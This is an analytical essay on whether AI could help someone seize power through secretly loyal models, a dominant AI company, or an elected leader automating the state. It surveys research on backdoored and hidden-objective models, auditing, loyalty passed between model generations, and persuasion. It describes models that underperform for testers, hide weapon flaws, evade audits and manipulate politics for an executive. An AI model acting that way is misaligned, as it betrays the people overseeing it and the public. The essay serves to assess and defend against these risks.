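Forethought concedes that secretly inserting a loyalty into a prominent AI system would be very difficult today, because the work is large and technical and somebody would probably notice. A conspiracy is also more likely to leak as more people learn of it. If each person who knows has an independent 5% chance of talking, a secret shared by 20 people holds about 36% of the time, and one shared by two people about 90% of the time.

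Forethought replies that if AI systems do the research, an executive can order the work without telling any employee. This is a good answer to the point about leaks, but it depends on how much AI research is actually automated and on whether the AI systems doing it would carry out such an order.

A plotter who uses AI systems instead of human researchers to build a secretly loyal AI may still leave records. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (Banerjee, 2026) points out that the plotter has to tell those systems what to do, probably in ordinary language. A company that keeps and reviews its staff's conversations with AI could catch the plot there, without having to understand everything the AI does afterwards. But Banerjee acknowledges that senior executives may be able to bypass the monitoring. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends tamper-proof logs, and Kwon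 and colleagues want limits on access to the training process that bind executives too. These measures only help if someone outside the executives' control reads the logs.

The threat of punishment should deter some people. A researcher caught inserting a secret loyalty would lose their career and perhaps go to prison, and the company could retrain the model without them. Foreign intelligence services are harder to deter because their officers are often out of reach of the courts.

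### Would the loyalty hold?

Training a model to be secretly loyal may also teach it something the plotter didn't intend. Banerjee mentions an experiment in which researchers trained models on insecure computer code and the models became hostile in general, even asserting that AI should enslave humans. A model trained to favour one dictator might similarly favour dictators everywhere, which people would notice. Later training could also gradually remove the loyalty.

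Banerjee doubts that the first problem will stop anyone, because two recent experiments produced hidden preferences that stayed within their intended bounds. But both involved fairly narrow behaviour. It is much harder to establish whether a model would stay loyal through years of updates and then help to overthrow a government, and the plotter can't rehearse this without creating evidence. Any test that showed the plotter that the model was loyal might also reveal that loyalty to an auditor.

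Cautious people might be deterred from making an AI secretly loyal to them by the risk that it is only pretending and would later seize power itself. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* suggests that many attackers might accept a 90% risk of an AI takeover for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence. If so, the risk would mostly deter the people who were already least dangerous.

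### What auditors have managed to find

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed that hidden behaviour planted in a language model could survive safety training. Some of that training taught the model to hide the behaviour better. The result is still the main reason to think that ordinary safety training alone won't remove a secret loyalty. But a follow-up by some of the same researchers found that fairly simple measurements of the model's internal activity could detect the planted behaviour. Lamerton and Roger (2026), who review this work in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, note that nobody knows whether those measurements would work on a model trained to resist detection.

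In a 2025 blind test, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three succeeded. Access to the training data seems to have mattered a lot, since *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* reports that the auditors identified the objective after finding the data that had implanted it.

Human teams are expensive, and each can audit a model for hidden behaviour only once. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) therefore built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and had an AI agent audit them repeatedly. One of the behaviours was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten allowed guesses about the model was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation and in 58% with the best extra tool. The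 average success rate across tools was about 22% on the hardest group of models.

These are poor results for a test that allowed ten guesses. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger one might do better. It often had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion, a mistake that better models should make less often. But the researchers had planted each behaviour through narrow extra training, and they warn that this may leave clearer traces than behaviour that had developed more diffusely.

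In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger described small models that were secretly loyal to a politician. They reported that audits limited to questioning the models mostly missed this loyalty, while checks of the training data found it.

Auditors' access therefore matters at least as much as their skill. Forethought wants them to have the model's internals, the training data and ideally the code and its full history of changes. A military that tests only the finished product has much less information. Its tests may also come too late if AI systems inside the company are already disloyal and are working to help their successors pass.

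Auditors have one advantage over people looking for accidental misalignment because they can start with a list of suspects. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority people whom a model might secretly serve, or 500 to 2,000 including all technical insiders at AI companies. Kwon cautions that checking each name takes a lot of work, because auditors have to tell real favouritism from noise across many situations. A test that wrongly flagged 2% of innocent names would raise about 40 false alarms in a list of 2,000.

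Another possible safeguard is Banerjee's proposal that models from different companies check each other's work, since someone who has corrupted one company's models has probably not corrupted everyone else's. This should catch a system that regularly slants its advice, but it would do much less against one that behaves perfectly until the day of the coup, because there would be no discrepancy to find. Banerjee also thinks one company will more likely than not pull far ahead of the others, and then no rival model would be good enough to check its work.

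### From one generation to the next

Companies replace their models often, so a secret loyalty trained into one model is of little use unless later models have it too. A new model could pick it up accidentally from training on text the old model wrote, or the old model could pass it on deliberately while helping to train the new one.

Models can accidentally inherit simple preferences from other models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave small models a favourite animal, then trained other models on number sequences produced by the first. When both were copies of the same model from the Pythia family, 97% of the trained models came to favour the animal more than any comparison model did. Among those, the chance of naming it typically rose by 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and a different family of models, only 14% did so, and the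 typical rise was 2.5 points. A model's ability to pass on a preference also developed separately from its ability to pick one up.

Kwon describes a related experiment in which fondness for the United Kingdom passed between model families even though filters had removed open references to the country. This suggests that content filters alone are not enough. But Kwon also says there is a large gap between such a sentiment and a strategic loyalty, which seems right. A vague fondness for the chief executive wouldn't be enough to make a new model hide that fondness, let alone help in a coup.

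Zhou and Sehwag (2026) report in *RSI Control* that leading models told to plant a hidden property in a small successor did so in 36% of runs, but in only 20% when the property was a goal. This is direct evidence about a single handover, but the models were following instructions, and the properties were mostly harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. The scenario requires several handovers in a row. A loyalty with a 90% chance of surviving each handover would have a 59% chance of surviving five. At 20% each, the chance falls to about 1 in 3,000. An obedient AI workforce could retry each handover until it worked, which would greatly improve those odds but leave more records.

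A plot would also be most exposed when a loyal model tries to pass its loyalty on to its successors. The model could slant its advice in many ways, but Kwon points out that it can't influence its successors without changing their training data, their code or some other part of how they are built. Defenders can monitor those parts of development, provided the AI systems they use to do so aren't already compromised. Banerjee expects attackers to wait until AI can train its successors on its own, because a loyalty could then spread without further human help. In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, Davidson (2026) similarly thinks these attacks become potentially catastrophic once AI matches expert human researchers.

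### In the ministry, and on the day

The US government already uses AI. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of federal employees said they used it daily or several times a week. They also report that the potential value of the Pentagon's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. According to Kwon and colleagues, leading models now serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support targeting in real operations.

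A disloyal model in such a position could mislead the plotter's opponents or leave weaknesses in important software. It couldn't surround the White House, because the armed forces still lack robots that can do what Reeves's do. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models don't have the awareness and agency to scheme on someone's behalf, though they think models may develop both soon.

A plotter would also need the AI to act only at the right time. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), agents tried to act on a goal inherited from an earlier agent in 72% of suitable situations, but also in 32% of unsuitable ones. That second rate would be dangerous for a plotter with thousands of copies at work in government offices. Forethought treats scale as an advantage for the plotter because a few compromised systems could give rise to an entire workforce, but any one of those copies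 could reveal the plot and lead investigators to suspect all the others.

The plotter could tell the model when to act instead of relying on it to judge the timing. The model would then need some way to recognise the plotter, and defenders could impersonate likely plotters to see whether its behaviour changed. No one has yet documented an AI system helping the person it secretly serves to seize power, or an experiment that covered every step from inserting the secret loyalty to carrying out a coup.

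### Grades for the premises

| Premise | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can insert a secret loyalty | Demonstrated for narrow loyalties, assumed for broad ones | Experimental models covertly favour a country or a politician |
| Colleagues do not notice | Inferred | Secrecy is very difficult today, but automated research would remove witnesses |
| Audits miss it | Demonstrated where auditors have limited access | Questioning often fails, while training data has exposed hidden goals |
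| Later systems inherit it | Demonstrated for simple preferences and some planted goals, assumed for a strategic loyalty over many generations | Experiments cover single handovers, mostly to small models |
| The systems reach the government or army | Observed for office work and targeting support, assumed for machines that could carry out a coup | Officials and soldiers already use leading models |
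| The systems act for their master at the right moment | Assumed | Agents in one experiment often acted at the wrong time |

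## Could one AI company or project become strong enough to overpower a state?

A company far enough ahead in AI might be able to overpower a state without waiting for an army to adopt its systems. It could design its own weapons or break into other people's computers, and outsiders might not know how strong it was until it acted. For this to happen, AI would have to take over AI research and speed it up. One project would have to get far ahead of its rivals, and its leaders would have to keep the best systems to themselves. They would then have to turn their lead into weapons, factories or hacking ability before the government stopped them.

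Most of the disagreement about this argument is over how much time a government would have to respond. A government could probably deal with an overly powerful company if it had five years, but it might not manage in five weeks.

### The feedback loop

The statistician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965 for what might follow once machines could design better machines. In the current version of the idea, AI systems find more efficient ways to train and run AI. They can then do more research on the same chips, which leads to further improvements.

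When AI is used to improve AI, whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, so that each doubling of capability also doubles the research workforce, and the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes 9 months (12 × 1.5 ÷ 2) and the third a little under 7. If each needs three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

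Even the accelerating version starts slowly. The tenth doubling is the first to take less than a month, and it begins about three years and eight months in. Tom Davidson thinks a more abrupt change is quite possible. In an estimate that Forethought cites, he gives a 40% chance that software improvements alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. Three years is roughly the time between the releases of GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

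The main reason for doubt is that AI research needs experiments, which require chips. A million AI researchers could think of a million experiments within hours and then wait months for the chips to run them.

No company has fully automated its research yet. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's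 computing power had also grown a lot, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from the agents.

Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of its progress. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both could be true if he used the term loosely to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help could be valuable for years without causing an intelligence explosion. Executives also have an incentive to make their progress sound dramatic.

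Benchmarks suggest faster change than the companies' internal records do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, published by the evaluation group METR in March 2025, found that the length of task AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months for six years. A more recent METR paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the abilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's benchmark with the companies' own data on real research work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

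A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or roughly three years at the seven-month pace. Naam also found that the gap was growing, so the delay could be longer. The delay is a good reason to distrust forecasts of full automation within a year, but a weaker reason to think automation isn't coming, because OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is worried enough about the acceleration that he wants companies to slow down voluntarily and has called for mandatory safety rules.

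### What a six-month lead is worth

If capability doubles every d months, a project that is six months ahead of a rival is ahead by a factor of

2^(6/d).

A six-month lead over a rival gives a larger advantage the faster capability doubles. The advantage is 1.4-fold if capability doubles every year, 1.8-fold at METR's seven-month pace, 4-fold if it doubles every three months, and 64-fold if it doubles every month.

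Davidson's estimate, near the extreme end of this range, would fit three years of progress into four months. At one doubling every seven months, three years is about five doublings. A four-month lead would then give about a 35-fold advantage, compared with about 1.5-fold at the seven-month pace.

These figures measure something like the length of task an AI can handle, and nobody knows how to convert that into political power. If one company's agents can work alone for 64 days and its rival's for only one, the first company will be much better at planning a cyberattack, but the government won't find it 64 times harder to arrest that company's chief executive.

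A lead in AI is also temporary, because a rival six months behind will have today's best system in six months, however fast capability is doubling. That may be plenty of time to exploit an unknown flaw in military software, but a new factory could easily take more than a year to build. By the time it opens, rivals will have better AI than the system that designed it, and the government can buy theirs. Rapid progress therefore favours plans that depend on software, at least until robots become very good at construction.

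No AI company currently has a long lead over its rivals. Cotra (2026) wrote in June, in *Could a company overpower nations?*, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail the leaders by some months. Forethought reported in 2025 that the cost of developing a frontier model was growing 2.5-fold each year, while the computing power needed to reach any given level of performance was falling to a third. Few organisations can afford to lead, but a follower who waits two years needs only a ninth of the computing power to match the leader's earlier performance.

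A leading AI company could try to extend its lead by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging their training runs. Forethought suggests that the company might also make rivals' models secretly loyal to itself. Unlike buying chips, sabotage is illegal, so a company that tried it would risk alerting the government well before it was ready to resist.

### Millions of workers, or billions

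Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI project could run between a million and ten billion copies of an AI as efficient as the human brain. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, almost five times the roughly 1,800 an average American works, so the copies would be equivalent to 5 million to 50 billion human workers. By comparison, the world has about 20 million full-time-equivalent workers in research and development.

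The range runs from a million copies to ten billion because of uncertainty about how much computing a mind needs. In the estimate, the brain performs somewhere between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second. Both ends of the range are based on hardware that performs 10^23 operations a second, which could run ten billion copies at the lower figure or a million at the higher one.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so the project would need the equivalent of 100 million of them. At 700 watts each, they would draw 70 gigawatts, about twice Britain's average electricity demand. Newer chips do more per watt, so they would need considerably less power. If a project had only a tenth of the assumed computing power, the estimate would fall to between half a million and five billion workers. The low end of that range is a third of Amazon's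 workforce.

AI workers also cost money and compete with each other for chips. Udinmwen reports that some of OpenAI's researchers already run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents, and a chip that is running a worker can't train the next model at the same time. A workforce of millions seems plausible if AI matches human experts by 2030, but a workforce of billions would also require AI workers to be cheap to run. A plotter may not need billions, though, because a million experts who never tire or talk to journalists would already be a formidable staff.

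### Who gets to use the best systems

Rivals can keep each other in check if they all have similar AI. Exclusive access removes that protection, whether one company has it or only some people within a company do. AI companies already use their models for months before releasing them. For example, Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. Some employees also use "helpful-only" versions, which have few of the safety restrictions in the public ones.

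As models become more dangerous, companies will have good reasons to limit access even among their own staff. Forethought worries that a chief executive could demand an exemption, perhaps by saying that monitoring slows down important work. If AI then replaced most of the researchers, very few people would know what the best system could do. The executive could tell the system to underperform when outsiders tested it.

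The clearest current case of a company restricting access to a powerful model involves hacking. In 2026 Anthropic built Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself, and decided it was too dangerous to release publicly. It gave access to selected partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers had similar tools. This was probably the right decision, but it let one private company choose who could defend themselves first.

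Anthropic and OpenAI said they had similarly restricted access to the findings of their encryption research and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 5 December 2026). They had told the US government about weaknesses that they said posed no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause the research, but the companies announced no pause in their statement.

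So private companies already hold knowledge that an intelligence agency considers sensitive. But two competing companies had it, and both told the government. A plotter would need to be the only one with such a discovery and keep it secret.

The ability to find software flaws also falls far short of the ability to command an army. AI agents can break into real companies, as OpenAI's did during an evaluation in July 2026, but today's armed forces have too few autonomous machines for a hacker to gain an army by seizing them. For now, a company with a lead in hacking could disrupt communications, steal secrets or blackmail officials, but it would still need soldiers to overpower a state.

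### Building an army in secret

A company might instead build its own weapons. This is the only military route Forethought describes that doesn't require the state to deploy autonomous machines first. AI systems would design the weapons and run the factories, so there would be no human workforce to blow the whistle.

A company might be able to build an armed force without a hidden weapons plant. Suppose it openly runs a factory that makes 500 general-purpose robots a day and secretly arms a week's output. It would have 3,500 armed robots, the same as the number of soldiers Park Chung-hee used to take Seoul. Forethought therefore wants governments to oversee factories based on what they could produce, regardless of their stated purpose.

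The example assumes robots that can search buildings and detain ministers, and factories that make 500 of them a day, neither of which exists yet. Somebody would also have to supply weapons and ammunition and test whether the robots could fight, and suppliers keep records. A company that tried to build all this from nothing would be easy to notice. The danger would be greater in a later economy already full of robots, where a large order for motors and batteries would look ordinary.

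### Winning without a fight

Cotra describes two ways a company could become more powerful than the government. It could keep its best AI internal and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military. Or it could sell AI to a government that has no adequate alternative. Cotra argues that governments will need AI to defend themselves against AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. If one company's systems are far better than everyone else's, the police and army may have to rely on them even for protection against that same company. If the company has secretly trained those systems to obey its chief executive over the normal chain of command, the government's own AI could be used against it.

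Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, published by the AI Futures Project in October 2025, gives the most detailed account of how this might happen. It builds on AI 2027, an earlier scenario by the same forecasting group, and borrows its fictional company, OpenBrain. By July 2027, hundreds of thousands of AI copies do most of OpenBrain's software research. The chief executive fears that the government will soon take control, and asks an unmonitored, helpful-only model whether it could make the company's future systems loyal to him.

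The model needs access to certain databases and needs some of the company's monitoring switched off. The executive gets a few compliant employees to do both by telling them he is running a confidential investigation into spies. Copies of the model then train the next system on corrupted data. When the president sets up an oversight committee soon afterwards, it relies on an AI that already works for the executive.

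In early 2028 the disloyal AI helps persuade the government to merge the country's AI computing power into one project. Suspicious rivals get permission to audit OpenBrain's system, but their tools are too weak to find anything. The government then uses the AI throughout the economy and asks it to develop autonomous weapons, and the AI hides flaws in them. The executive never needs to exploit these flaws. The AI improves his speeches, promotes favourable stories about him and quietly undermines his opponents, until the elected president is only a figurehead.

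OpenBrain leads its American rivals by only three to six months, but progress is so fast that this is enough to defeat their audits. The lead matters mostly because it hides the secret loyalty. The government hands over what the executive needs more because it is persuaded to than because it is overpowered.

The scenario rests on several debatable assumptions, including that developers can give AI the goals they want and that nobody can reliably check which goals it has. The AI Futures Project admits that these two are hard to reconcile, because a developer who can't check an AI's goals will struggle to know whether the training worked. The executive likewise can't tell whether the AI is only pretending to be loyal. The group puts the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator at 2% to 20% if humanity avoids an AI takeover, but it also thinks a suitably concerned government should be able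 to prevent such a dictatorship.

In the forum discussion of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, one reader thought subtle manipulation would multiply the CEO's chance of becoming a dictator by ten at most, for example from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The reader later accepted that the AI in the scenario is far better at politics than they had assumed, and kept the objection only for weaker systems. That seems fair, because the story is much less convincing if the AI is only as good as the best human campaign staff.

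### Police, courts and power stations

Governments have strong advantages over companies. Data centres are large, their locations are known, and they need a great deal of electricity, which a state can cut off. Police can arrest executives, and courts can freeze a company's money. The US government has already shown, in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, that it will coerce a leading AI company. Even the chief executive of OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, acts early because he expects to lose an open contest with the state.

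These powers only help if officials know what is happening and act in time. If AI capability doubled every month, the company's systems would be 64 times as capable at the end of a six-month inquiry as at the start. With yearly doubling, they would be about 1.4 times as capable, so the delay would matter much less. Officials may also hesitate to shut down a company whose AI runs their cyber defences, particularly if they fear that China is catching up.

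An open fight between a company and a functioning state therefore seems the least likely version of this scenario, at least until there are large numbers of capable robots. The company would do better to become the government's indispensable supplier. That plan depends on officials buying AI they can't check, and officials can more easily avoid doing that while several companies offer similar systems. Forethought thinks a coup is still a serious risk with several leading projects, but significantly more likely with only one.

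Cotra doubts that governments can deliberately keep several companies about equally capable, and worries that a closer race would leave less time for safety work. She would instead require companies to sell access to any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law over the company's leaders when the two conflict. Independent inspectors would have to check both. But the sales rule would have forced Anthropic to either sell Mythos to everyone or not use it at all. Forethought recommends sharing dangerous systems with a limited set of auditors, public bodies and academics, which would avoid that choice, though someone would have to decide who gets access.

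### A single national project

The government could also create the dominant project itself. In 2024 a US congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AI. In October 2026 President Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. The task force does not merge the leading American companies, which still compete with each other. But one reader of Cotra's essay thought that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and that it would bring its own risks of concentrated power.

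A single project could spend more on safety because it wouldn't be racing domestic rivals, and it might protect its models better from foreign spies. Forethought nonetheless advises against centralisation unless other risks make it necessary. Nobody outside the project would have the expertise to audit it, and one hidden loyalty or software flaw could affect everything the government and army used. The project would also have little commercial reason to share its best systems. Merging the companies that now compete could extend the leading project's advantage from months to years.

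Nationalisation would transfer much of a chief executive's power to whoever runs the government project or can dismiss its head. If a government merges a country's AI companies, Forethought recommends that legislators, courts and ideally allied countries share oversight, and that several organisations sell access to the merged project's AI. Otherwise, a head of state could gain the exclusive access that people feared a chief executive would have.

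### Grades for the premises

| Premise | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research | Observed for many short tasks, assumed for the whole process | OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks alone |
| Automation causes an intelligence explosion | Inferred | A feedback loop is possible, but chips and harder problems could slow it |
| One project pulls far ahead | Inferred | Leading companies are months apart, though faster progress would make those months matter more |
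| A few people keep the best systems to themselves | Observed for restricted release, inferred for a handful of leaders | Anthropic limited access to Mythos, but to many staff and outside partners |
| The lead gives enough hacking power to seize a state | Demonstrated for finding and exploiting flaws, assumed for seizing a state | Current armed forces have few autonomous machines to take over |
| The lead produces a secret army | Assumed | The necessary robots and factories do not exist |
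| The state reacts too late | Inferred | Governments can cut power and make arrests, but may not know when they need to |

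## Could an elected leader use AI to dismantle the checks on their power?

An elected leader who wants unchecked power has to weaken the courts, officials, journalists and opponents who can stop them. They already direct the police and the civil service, so they don't need a secret army or a lead in AI research. Leaders have weakened these checks many times without AI, and it is harder to say how much AI would add. Researchers have shown that AI can change people's minds in a conversation, but there is very little evidence that it has helped any elected leader escape a check on their power.

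### Hungary without AI

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53% of the vote in Hungary's 2010 election, which the electoral system turned into 68% of the seats. Two-thirds of the country's single-chamber parliament can change the constitution, so Fidesz could legally rewrite it.

The new majority ended the opposition's say in nominating Constitutional Court judges and expanded the court from 11 seats to 15. It removed most of the court's power over tax and budget laws. It filled a new media council with its own nominees for nine-year terms. In 2011 it passed a new constitution without opposition votes. It lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out more than 200 of them without the government having to dismiss anyone individually.

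Fidesz then rewrote the electoral law, cutting parliament from 386 seats to 199 and redrawing the districts. In 2014 its share of the vote fell to 45%, but it won 133 seats, the minimum for a two-thirds majority. In 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released, friendly owners gave more than 400 media outlets to a single pro-government foundation, and the government exempted the deal from competition review.

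Orbán lost in April 2026, after 16 years in power. Péter Magyar's party won the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution, according to *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026), an analysis from the Polish research institute OSW. In June Magyar's government limited prime ministers to eight years in office and applied the limit retroactively, which stops Orbán from returning. A month later parliament passed an amendment aimed at removing the president, who is widely seen as an Orbán loyalist (ABC News, *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president*, 2026). Many Hungarians support this effort, but analysts quoted in *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?* (Hanson, 2026) warn of a backlash. Magyar can undo Orbán's work as Orbán did it, quickly, because two-thirds of Hungary's single-chamber parliament can change almost anything.

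Power in Hungary never became extremely concentrated by Stead and Hobbs's standard, because the opposition could still win an election. AI would therefore make the biggest difference if it helped a leader like Orbán avoid or ignore a defeat like his in April 2026.

### Officials who can refuse

Orbán's main steps needed votes in parliament, which AI can't cast, and hardly any of them required officials to break the law. When a leader wants something plainly illegal, such as throwing away ballots or jailing a rival on invented charges, officials matter more because they may refuse or tell a journalist.

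In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher (2025) calls this kind of resistance an implicit guardrail and argues that full automation would remove it. Forethought imagines a popular president who deploys AI throughout the executive branch and has it put presidential directives first, with only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest and the press objects, but the courts let the automation proceed. Forethought's Rose Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that such a leader could later cancel an election because much of the government's workforce would be willing to break the law for them. She also worries that AI systems might have no way to report wrongdoing.

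A leader would benefit from replacing officials with obedient AI long before replacing all of them. If each official has an independent 5% chance of leaking an illegal order, an order that passes through 50 officials stays secret about 8% of the time. If obedient AI replaces 40 of them, that rises to about 60%. The remaining ten could still refuse to carry out the order, and the AI's records could expose the plan to any outsider able to read them.

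The president in Forethought's story might only want faster and cheaper services. The danger could come years later, from the same leader in a crisis or from a successor.

American officials already use AI widely, mostly as a tool. In April 2025 Reuters reported that Trump appointees had told Environmental Protection Agency managers that Elon Musk's team was using AI to look for staff messages hostile to Trump or Musk. The agency denied using AI to make personnel decisions with Musk's team. In June 2025 ProPublica reported that Musk's cost-cutting effort had used an AI tool to pick out Department of Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel, and that the tool had misread the value of some of them.

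Neither case shows AI replacing officials who had refused an order. Federal employment fell sharply in 2025, mostly because of resignation offers and ordinary dismissals, which the administration could have arranged without AI.

### Cheap enforcement and legal loopholes

Governments can't enforce every law against everyone, so they choose which cases to pursue. A leader can punish opponents by enforcing the law mainly against them, but investigations take a lot of staff time.

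Suppose a tax office wants to audit 20,000 people who have donated to the opposition. At 40 hours each, that is 800,000 hours of work, or a year's work for about 440 officials. If AI did the audits and a person spent an hour checking each result, about 11 officials could finish in the same time. Many of the cases would probably be genuine, since people with complicated finances make mistakes. The abuse would be that the office never audited the government's own donors, and no single defendant could prove that from their own file. A court could detect it by comparing audit rates for the two groups, but only if the government handed over the data.

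The US government has already used AI to choose targets for enforcement. In 2025 the State Department began Catch and Revoke, a programme that used AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas, so that officials could cancel their visas. AI probably did not change the outcome much. At a trial that July, an immigration official testified that most of the names his team had looked into came from Canary Mission, a website that publishes profiles of pro-Palestinian activists. In September a federal judge ruled that the government's policy of targeting noncitizens for such speech was unconstitutional.

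Forethought also expects advanced AI to find legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. It might, but a head of government seems to need the least help with this. Fidesz came up with its change to judges' retirement age using human lawyers, and a leader needs only a few good lawyers to find such weaknesses.

AI might help an elected leader more by producing legal measures faster than courts can review them. The EU's top court ruled against Hungary's lower retirement age for judges in November 2012, but by then the government had filled many of the posts. If a government could prepare 200 such measures in a year and the courts could decide only 50, most would take effect for some time even if judges eventually struck down every one. Courts can issue emergency orders, and they could also use AI to work faster. No experiment has yet compared how much AI would help each side.

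### What the persuasion experiments measured

Persuasion has by far the best evidence. The largest set of experiments is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). The researchers asked 76,977 British adults to rate their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with one of 19 language models, which argued for the position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues in total.

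Agreement rose 9.4 points more on average than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would raise this to 15.9 points, and to 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

Tailoring the AI's message to each voter, which many people fear, added less than half a point to its persuasive effect. Supplying plenty of facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy the team tried, but about 30% of the claims in the most persuasive set-ups were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

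The team also trained a small, freely available model to choose its most persuasive replies, and it was then as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. This makes it less likely that a leader could keep persuasive AI away from the opposition.

Voters seem harder to persuade about candidates than about policies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the candidate the AI backed rose by two to three points out of 100, and about a third of that increase remained a month later. By comparison, political advertising probably changes vote choice by less than one percentage point.

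AI is now also more persuasive than skilled humans, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with tournament winners, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000, but the AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching, so its advantage probably came from saying more in the time available.

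Five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. A campaign that relied on such conversations would have to hold them close to election day or keep repeating them.

These results all measure opinions, but a leader needs votes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour by asking people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on behaviour was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Such an effect could still help a leader who mainly needs supporters to turn out,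 although signing a petition takes less effort than voting.

### From a paid conversation to an election

Participants in these experiments were paid to talk about politics. A leader's campaign would have to get voters to do so voluntarily, or slip its arguments into conversations about other things.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the stealthy approach in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot, let 3,160 Americans get used to it for four weeks, then divided them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and some of their members had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

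The open conversation moved opinion about ten times as far as the eight-week stealth campaign. If the question had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have changed the vote by 21 percentage points and the stealth campaign by one, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the stealth group never encountered the subject. Even among those who did, opinions didn't change much.

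The stealth group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it. A company could try harder to sway users, by training the model to persuade or having it raise politics more often, but it would be easier to catch. Velez and his co-authors chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, so they expect even smaller effects in a high-profile election.

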